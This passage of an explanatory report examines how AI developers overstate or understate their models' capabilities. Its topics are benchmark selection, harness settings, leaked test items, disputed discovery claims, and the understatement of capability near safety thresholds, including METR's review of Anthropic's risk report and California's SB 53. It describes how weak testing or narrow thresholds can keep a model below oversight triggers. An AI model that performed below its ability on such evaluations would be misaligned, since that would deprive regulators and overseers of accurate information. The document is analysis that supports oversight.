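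Large investors also examine a company before they buy, a process called due diligence, and it does show them unflattering figures. The documents that Jin describes showed OpenAI's investors an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of quarterly revenue. Such details seem to affect valuations. In October 2026, some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of learning more about its finances, according to Khaleej Times. AI shares were falling generally at the time, so the new information may explain only part of the change.

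However, financial accounts describe past sales, and investors find it much harder to check what an unreleased model can do. They also have less power to insist on answers when plenty of others want to buy a company's shares. Orders for Anthropic's shares reached nearly seven times the number on sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

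Some of the best-informed investors have other business with the developers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Nvidia, the chip supplier, agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in the November offering. These companies may know a lot about demand for Claude, but they could profit from Anthropic's spending even if its shares did badly, so their investments are weaker evidence that they believe its claims.

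Executives sometimes warn investors while raising money from them. In August 2025 Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, while OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $500 billion. In September 2026 he called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. These remarks went partly against his own interest, but he was not admitting to weaknesses in OpenAI's technology. He also called AI the most important development in a very long time, and an investor could accept both statements and conclude that only OpenAI's competitors were overpriced.

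### Hiring and pay in shares

Researchers have practical reasons to join a company that seems to be ahead. It can offer them better models to work with, more computing power for experiments and strong colleagues. Those paid in shares also have a financial reason to care whether its lead will last.

Optimism about a company makes it cheaper to pay people in shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI can give a researcher $5 million in shares with a stake about a third smaller than it would have needed at $852 billion. Interfax-Ukraine reports that OpenAI's share-based pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a quarter of its revenue.

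Bidding for researchers became especially intense in the summer of 2025, when Meta was building a new AI laboratory. Altman said in June that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to some of his staff. Meta's chief technology officer told Meta employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people could expect offers that large. Altman had a motive to make Meta's offers sound desperate, while Meta had reason to play them down so that its existing staff wouldn't ask for the same. Meta may have had to pay extra because it seemed to be behind, as its most recent models had disappointed many developers, but it could also afford to pay more.

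There is little direct evidence that claims of progress help companies recruit. The closest comes from a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express in June 2026. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees that the company considered Anthropic's financial figures inflated. Two people told Reuters that her messages were meant to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's rapid growth. This suggests that OpenAI's managers thought morale depended on which company seemed to be winning. But the messages were about revenue and went to existing employees. Comparing the share of job offers that researchers accept before and after a major announcement would provide better evidence, but companies do not normally publish those figures.

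Employees who are paid in shares have a financial interest in what the public believes about their company. An engineer who describes an impressive unreleased model to a journalist may be raising the value of her own shares. If she can sell them next month, she may gain from excitement that later proves unjustified, while someone who has to hold shares for years has more reason to want accurate expectations. Anthropic's co-founders sold 23.65 million shares in the November offering, worth almost $2 billion at the offer price. Some of the company's employees have pledged shares to charity and won't profit personally from them, but they may still want a high price so that the charities receive more.

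### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which first invested in the company in 2019, attached consequences to a claim about capability. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI created artificial general intelligence (AGI), as The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) explains. The contract defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

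Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's board was at first to decide when the company had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to claim AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim, and the definition was vague enough for them to argue over it at length. The clause could also help OpenAI in negotiations even if it never declared AGI. Declaring it would have been risky, because Microsoft was a major investor and supplied much of OpenAI's computing power.

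Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025 to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, so it still stood to gain from a successful declaration, but an announcement alone would no longer be enough.

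In April 2026 the companies removed the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a licence until 2032 however far the technology advances, and that OpenAI's payments run until 2030, up to a cap. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that it had wanted certainty, without "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". Microsoft evidently saw the clause as a serious business risk, but it could have done so without believing that AGI was close, since a premature declaration might also have led to an expensive dispute. OpenAI can still use talk of AGI to attract investors and recruits, but declaring AGI would no longer end Microsoft's licence or the payments it receives.

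## Test scores and discovery claims checked by outsiders

Developers seldom claim to have reached AGI. They more often support a new model with its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks used to test many models. An accurate score can still mislead customers about what they are buying, because the developer chooses which version of the model is tested, how much computing power it uses and what software surrounds it. Outsiders have repeated some of these tests, and their results show how much these choices matter.

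### Publishing the best of many versions

On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, members of the public type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers, LMArena, turn the votes into a rating for each model. Luck in the voting moves every rating up or down a little.

Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200, and luck typically moves each copy's rating by 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 1,215, or about 1,220 with 27 copies. The company can truthfully publish the highest rating, although none of the copies is better than the others.

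*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. To measure the advantage of submitting several versions, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

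LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores was noise. But when a company can publish the higher of two scores, noise can raise its published score. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's first reply didn't address this point.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. The calculation above gives the same figure for 50 copies if luck moves each rating by 5 points instead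 of 10. Neither side was neutral, since LMArena was defending its own product and many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard.

When the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because the company has found the one voters like best. Customers benefit only if they get that version. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had raised Llama 4's benchmark scores by testing an internal version. Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so they could not calculate how much of Llama 4's rating came from selection.

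LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model at once, it would mark the published rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This would remove most of the luck from the rating, but outsiders would still not see the versions that did badly.

### More computing power than customers get

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a reasoning model called o3 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI said that o3 had solved just over 25% of them and that earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and reported on 18 April that it had solved about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

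At least three things had changed between the two tests. OpenAI had used a lot of computing power for each answer. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology. The released model was also different. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested o3 before its release, said every version on sale was smaller than the one it had tested, BusinessGhana reports. An OpenAI employee said the company had adjusted the released model for speed and everyday use. Finally, the December figure came from a set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290.

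If the newer set kept all 180 of the old problems, the change of problems can account for at most 6 of the 15 percentage points. The released model solved 10% of the 290 problems, or 29. Even if it failed every added problem, it solved 29 of the original 180, or 16%. The remaining 9 points or more came from the model, the computing power, the software around it or chance, and the published results do not separate these.

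Epoch's retest did not show that the December score was false, and Chen had mentioned the special settings. But customers who expected a model that solved a quarter of the problems got one that solved a tenth.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and, Fortune (2025) reports, apparently told Epoch to keep the funding secret until OpenAI presented o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and could see the solutions to all but a reserved set. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material. Comparing o3's results on the reserved problems with its results on the others would be a good way to test whether this access had helped.

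### The software around the model

A model takes a test inside a harness, the software that passes it each question, gives it tools and controls what it can remember. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the harness for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark made its models look much worse than they were. The benchmark is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs it, uses the same harness for every company's models.

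OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, therefore had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep its comparisons fair.

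When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on unpublished games. The results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for Anthropic's model, its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). "Effort" is the setting that controls how long a model reasons.

| Model and effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
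| GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 30.2% | – |

The outside test confirmed OpenAI's score of 99.9%, which was higher than the 98.6% in a draft OpenAI had sent to journalists. The figure may have changed because of the effort setting, since Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort in ARC Prize's table. According to OpenAI's launch page, its scores are the highest at any effort level.

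The comparison with other models was much less fair. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, both from the standard harness, and notes in a footnote that Astra used OpenAI's own harness. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued that 7.8% understated Sol's ability, yet it used that figure as the baseline for Astra's improvement.

On the standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points instead of the advertised 92, so about 40% of the advertised lead came from the change of harness. Its lead over Opus 5 shrinks further, from 70 points to 25 in the closest comparison. That comparison is at high effort, the only setting at which ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5, and Astra scored 54.8% there.

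These are still large gains. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Anthropic's Opus 5 cleared every level. If so, Opus 5 did far better with Nvidia's harness than in the official test, and Astra's near-perfect score does not show that it would beat a rival with an equally good harness. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses.

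The 99.9% score is more relevant to a buyer who will use Astra in OpenAI's products, because those products include the memory features. A buyer comparing the models themselves needs the score from the standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

OpenAI changed other scores on the same page after publishing it. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. The mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and later returned to 87.8%. That test has only about 40 problems, so the ten-point drop amounted to four answers. Two Stanford researchers suspected that OpenAI had rerun tests until the results looked better. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at the company Snorkel AI, thought late changes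 were normal because developers are still adjusting the model and its settings. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures, and some of the corrections favoured Anthropic. Outsiders would need the records of every run to decide between these explanations.

Independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis showed a smaller advance. OpenAI's page includes some of the results, which are hard to reconcile with its claims that Astra is the world's most intelligent model and the best for software engineering. On the firm's general index, Astra scored 61.2, almost the same as Sol's 60.9, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Opus 5 also scored slightly higher than Astra on the coding index. OpenAI disclosed the unfavourable results, but readers had to find them among dozens of others.

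### Faulty tests and leaked questions

Sometimes a score is misleading because the benchmark is flawed. In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix real problems from software projects, and automatic tests check its fixes. In 2024 OpenAI asked professional programmers to review a sample of the problems, and it discarded more than two-thirds of the sample because the descriptions were too vague or the tests might reject correct fixes. The remaining 500 problems became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 16% on the original set and 33% on the new one, so the old benchmark had probably understated what models could do.

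In February 2026 OpenAI also published an audit of the new set, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The company examined 138 problems that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that failed those 82 problems and solved all the others would score about 84%. One that scored much higher might have matched the flawed tests' exact requirements by chance or reproduced the published answer from its training data.

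Flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so the two errors partly cancel out and a reader cannot tell from the total score which error is larger. OpenAI competed on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it was judging, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark as flawed in September 2026.

Testers can reduce the risk of leaks by using questions newer than the training data. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39% on weaknesses from June to August 2026, while Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the decline may come from memorised answers to the original problems and some from the new problems being harder, and the two effects can't be separated using these scores. But Astra's lead over Sol was larger on the new problems, which suggests that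 memorisation does not explain its improvement over Sol.

### Claims of discovery

Companies can overstate discoveries as well as test scores, because an answer that seems new may already have been published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left behind. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no published solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, and Weil deleted his post.

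That gap was entirely due to error. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search but had not produced the ten new solutions Weil described. He may well have misunderstood the word "open", and asking Bloom before posting would have prevented the mistake.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system. The New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a research group in Copenhagen disputed the credit. The group said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts may be partly true, because Claude could have added something new to the group's work. To measure Claude's contribution, an outsider would have to compare what the group told Claude with what Claude added.

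Similar questions arose over a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased system had proved such a breakdown can happen. It published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

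Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved on the day of the announcement. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

Lean can confirm that a piece of code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to check that this statement matches the real problem, and that the written paper makes the same argument as the code. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that Lemma 8.6 in the written paper claims a stronger estimate than the corresponding code proves. The Lean check therefore does not guarantee that the paper is correct.

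According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. On this evidence, OpenAI was probably right about the result and wrong to present the code as a formal version of the paper.

Outsiders know less about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's programming tool Codex. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the system on their sessions and said he got no answer. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, but it could not rule out that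 anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The proof could therefore be correct and still give a misleading impression of what the system can do unaided, as a correct answer to a leaked test question can.

Customers could not easily have repeated the feat. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. It disclosed these figures and that it had set the system to work on all six of the Clay institute's unsolved problems, so readers could see that the announced success was one of six attempts.

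In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others might contain errors. Checking them will take time. At a meeting in London that month, mathematicians complained that papers from AI companies were almost impossible for people to follow.

A later claim has fared better with outside reviewers. On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use every day rests on sound mathematics. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI chose the physicists, but they published the code, about a million lines, so others can repeat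 the check. They did not release the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they did not fully understand.

Anthropic's mathematicians face the same kind of scrutiny. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their own Navier–Stokes paper, which claims that a flow can break down with no outside force, whereas OpenAI's proof relies on one. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends. Other mathematicians cannot finish checking the proof until they do.

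## Why a company might understate what its models can do

Fewer people check a claim that is too low than one that is too high. Competitors, customers and critics all have reasons to check an inflated score. But customers rarely need to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and most couldn't run the test safely. In the best-documented case so far, outsiders found an understatement only because the company let them read its private records.

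### What a company gains from a lower claim

Safety thresholds create the most direct motive. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer's policy requires safeguards, such as better protection against theft or filters that refuse risky requests. These safeguards cost money, can delay a launch and annoy legitimate users such as security researchers. A company whose model scores just below the threshold avoids these problems.

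The company's own testers could detect a result that was too low, as could outside evaluators who can use the model without its safeguards, but ordinary users usually couldn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are a single model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the general release, won't perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who tested only Fable would underestimate the model in those fields, although Anthropic discloses the difference.

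Some legal duties depend on size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are so far above that revenue limit that they gain nothing by understating their size. A smaller developer near a limit might gain by leaving part of its training out of the count, although California's definition includes later fine-tuning. Outsiders can estimate computing power from the number of chips and the length of a training run, but if the estimate could be off by a factor of two, they can't tell whether a model near the limit is above it. A regulator with the company's records could. Duties that depend on capability are easier to avoid, because the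 company usually measures capability itself.

Liability gives companies a reason to avoid writing down predictions that their models could cause harm. If a model contributes to a disaster, a court may ask whether the developer could have foreseen it, and an internal memo that predicted the disaster would help the victims' case. A company may therefore describe the danger in softer terms or, as Ezell and Bucknall warned, not test for it at all. This protects the company only in part, because courts in negligence cases generally also consider what a careful company should have known, and a failure to warn can itself lead to liability. Victims who sue can often obtain internal documents, so they may discover an understatement, but only after the harm and perhaps years later.

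Companies may also understate what their models can do to calm public anger about jobs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In April 2026, after a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called some of the public conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible" and said companies needed to explain better how people would benefit. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, connects his remarks with an NBC News poll in which 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively.

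Lehane was asking companies to change their emphasis, not to hide what their models can do. He also had some evidence for saying that extreme predictions had not come true. Angelo cites a study of 6,000 executives, the vast majority of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations. Economists can check claims about jobs against employment figures, but these will show a change only after employers have made it. A quicker check is to compare what a company tells the public about jobs with what its sales staff tell employers about saving labour.

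Finally, companies keep information from their rivals. From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but they lead to the same redactions, so readers can't tell how much each one mattered. Evaluators working under a confidentiality agreement are probably the only outsiders who could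 notice if a company used secrecy to make its progress look slower.

### How to understate without a false sentence

A company can get a low result by testing a model weakly. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 10% of its attempts. If the company lets it try once, it has a 90% chance of failing, and the company can truthfully report the failure. An attacker who lets it try 20 times has a 1 − 0.9^20 = 88% chance of at least one success. The software around a model also affects its score. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games by changing two settings. It had a strong reason to look for those settings because the low score was embarrassing. A company has much less reason to look for better settings when its model does badly on a test of weapons knowledge.

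The definition of a threshold can also be too narrow. A developer might worry that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace, but set its threshold at a model that can completely replace a human researcher. Models could then make research much faster without reaching the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the overall argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't account for the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

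Anthropic has also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July, it said the model did not cross this threshold and was "not close to substituting for" its researchers and engineers. But judging one model at a time can hide a trend. If each new model speeds up research by 15% compared with the one before, five models in a row will about double the pace (1.15^5 ≈ 2.0), even though no single model does.

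A company can truthfully say it "cannot rule out" that its model has a dangerous ability whether it thinks the chance is 5% or 95%. It can therefore use the phrase to sound less worried than it is when it privately thinks the model probably has the ability, or to sound careful when it thinks this very unlikely. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and in September it confirmed that Astra had. Outsiders could not tell from the August statement how likely OpenAI thought this was, but they could have if OpenAI had given even a rough probability.

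Companies can also disclose late, or say that they ran a test without giving the result. Zvi Mowshowitz complained of the second practice when he reviewed the documents that Google and Anthropic published with their models in late 2025. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he contrasts Google's brief overview with Anthropic's 150 pages, but notes tests reported without results in both.

When a company discloses new models late, people who judge it by its released models alone will underestimate its pace, sometimes by a measurable amount. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the difference came from new models that Anthropic had not yet released. Three such models had finished training between July and October, according to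 The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Claude's 26% and the missing doubling

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Days later, it reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Both statements could be true, because the share of research Claude leads is a different measure from the pace of progress.

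Raj explains the scale behind the 26% in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, where AI is not involved, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 4, "leads", Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, "collaborates", it does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured was at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

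The share of work that Claude leads does not determine how fast the work goes. If Claude did 26% of it instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the old time, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. More realistically, suppose that Claude makes the work it leads four times as fast and the 64% on which it collaborates one and a half times as fast, and has no effect on the remaining 10%. Then the overall speed is

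1 / (0.26/4 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10) = 1.7 times the old speed.

If Claude instead doubled the speed of the collaborative work, research would be 2.1 times as fast as before. The 26% figure is therefore consistent with research moving at either less or more than twice its old speed.

Speeding up research work also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and put the overall pace of improvement at about twice the old rate.

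METR's figures are also consistent with the system card's finding. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. If the total pace was 1.9 times the old one, AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, short of a doubling. But METR would not have been surprised by a true total anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at 3 the contribution of AI would be well past a doubling.

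The statements served different audiences. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented the 26% as information for the public and governments while the world considers slowing AI development. It came out less than a week after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. President Trump had dismissed such fears as "a hoax", Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A high and rising number supported Amodei's argument and may also have impressed customers. The system card was for readers who wanted to know whether the new model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic gave them the answer that was more convenient for a launch, although that doesn't make it false. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the same card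 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so its readers had some warning.

A risk report that Anthropic published in August provides stronger evidence of understatement. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out the possibility that the speed-up exceeded 2, which Anthropic took seriously in private. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic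 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's understatement was mild, but it mattered because its estimate was so close to the threshold.

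On 10 November Anthropic declared in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, gave the opposite answer for that model and called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two answers can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The answer therefore depends heavily on which of these is assessed. Anthropic's answer changed from no to yes within seven weeks of the Opus 5.5 card, partly because it had begun to count models that did not exist yet.

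A wish to hide progress does not explain this sequence very well, because Anthropic invited METR in, gave it unreleased test scores and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic's chief executive was also telling the public at the time that AI was speeding up AI research. The August sentence could also have come from caution about a borderline figure or a habit of simplifying for the public.

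Still, METR could find the discrepancy only because Anthropic gave it access. An earlier review of a different part of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based solely on the company's internal version, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a company with something to hide could have used the veto or never asked for a review.

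### Companies that rated their models as dangerous

OpenAI has repeatedly said that its own models crossed a safety threshold, sometimes before it was sure, which suggests that such thresholds don't regularly lead developers to understate what their models can do. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, for cybersecurity. These decisions placed an extra burden on the company, because its policy requires safeguards before a model rated High can be released.

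The "Critical" rating for Astra in September 2026 had larger consequences for OpenAI. The company limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A company determined to stay below its thresholds would have looked for a reason to rate Astra "High" instead. The rating was not entirely against OpenAI's interest, since some buyers may take danger as a sign of quality, but it is hard to reconcile with a general policy of understatement.

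Competition is another reason to doubt that companies hide their strength. A developer that pretended to have a mediocre model would lose customers, recruits and investors to one that didn't. Developers could avoid this by agreeing to pretend together, but they don't trust one another enough, and any newcomer could undermine the agreement by publishing better scores. Customers would also discover the real quality of a released model within days.

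This argument is convincing for general ability and for skills that customers pay for, such as programming, but much weaker for skills that few customers want, such as designing a virus. A developer can advertise its model's programming ability and test only lightly for knowledge of viruses without losing sales. Competition also doesn't prevent a company from keeping its best model private for several months, particularly if the company is using it to help build the next one.

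Some companies also ask for regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has already taken towards them. An executive who wants new laws has to persuade politicians that AI is powerful, which encourages stronger claims. But the same executive may still prefer a modest result for a model the company is about to release.

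### Laws against playing down the risks

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model safety laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively), and the EU AI Act has rules for the most capable general-purpose models. These laws prohibit companies from misleading people or regulators about the dangers the laws cover, but a company may still understate how well its model programs.

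SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A true statement can still break the law if it is misleading. However, the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that tested its models poorly but in good faith might have a defence.

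California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials therefore learn something about unreleased models, but the public doesn't get the summaries. The law doesn't require an independent audit, only that a developer disclose how far it used outside evaluators. A developer may redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

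Employees are probably the most likely to expose an understatement, since they see the original results. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. SB 53 gives less protection to an engineer who works on something else but sees a worrying result.

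The penalty in California is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic booked $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. The fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain a month's sales from a false statement. A lawsuit by the attorney general might do more, because it would expose internal documents and bring bad publicity.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general can sue developers that make false statements or fail to report, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

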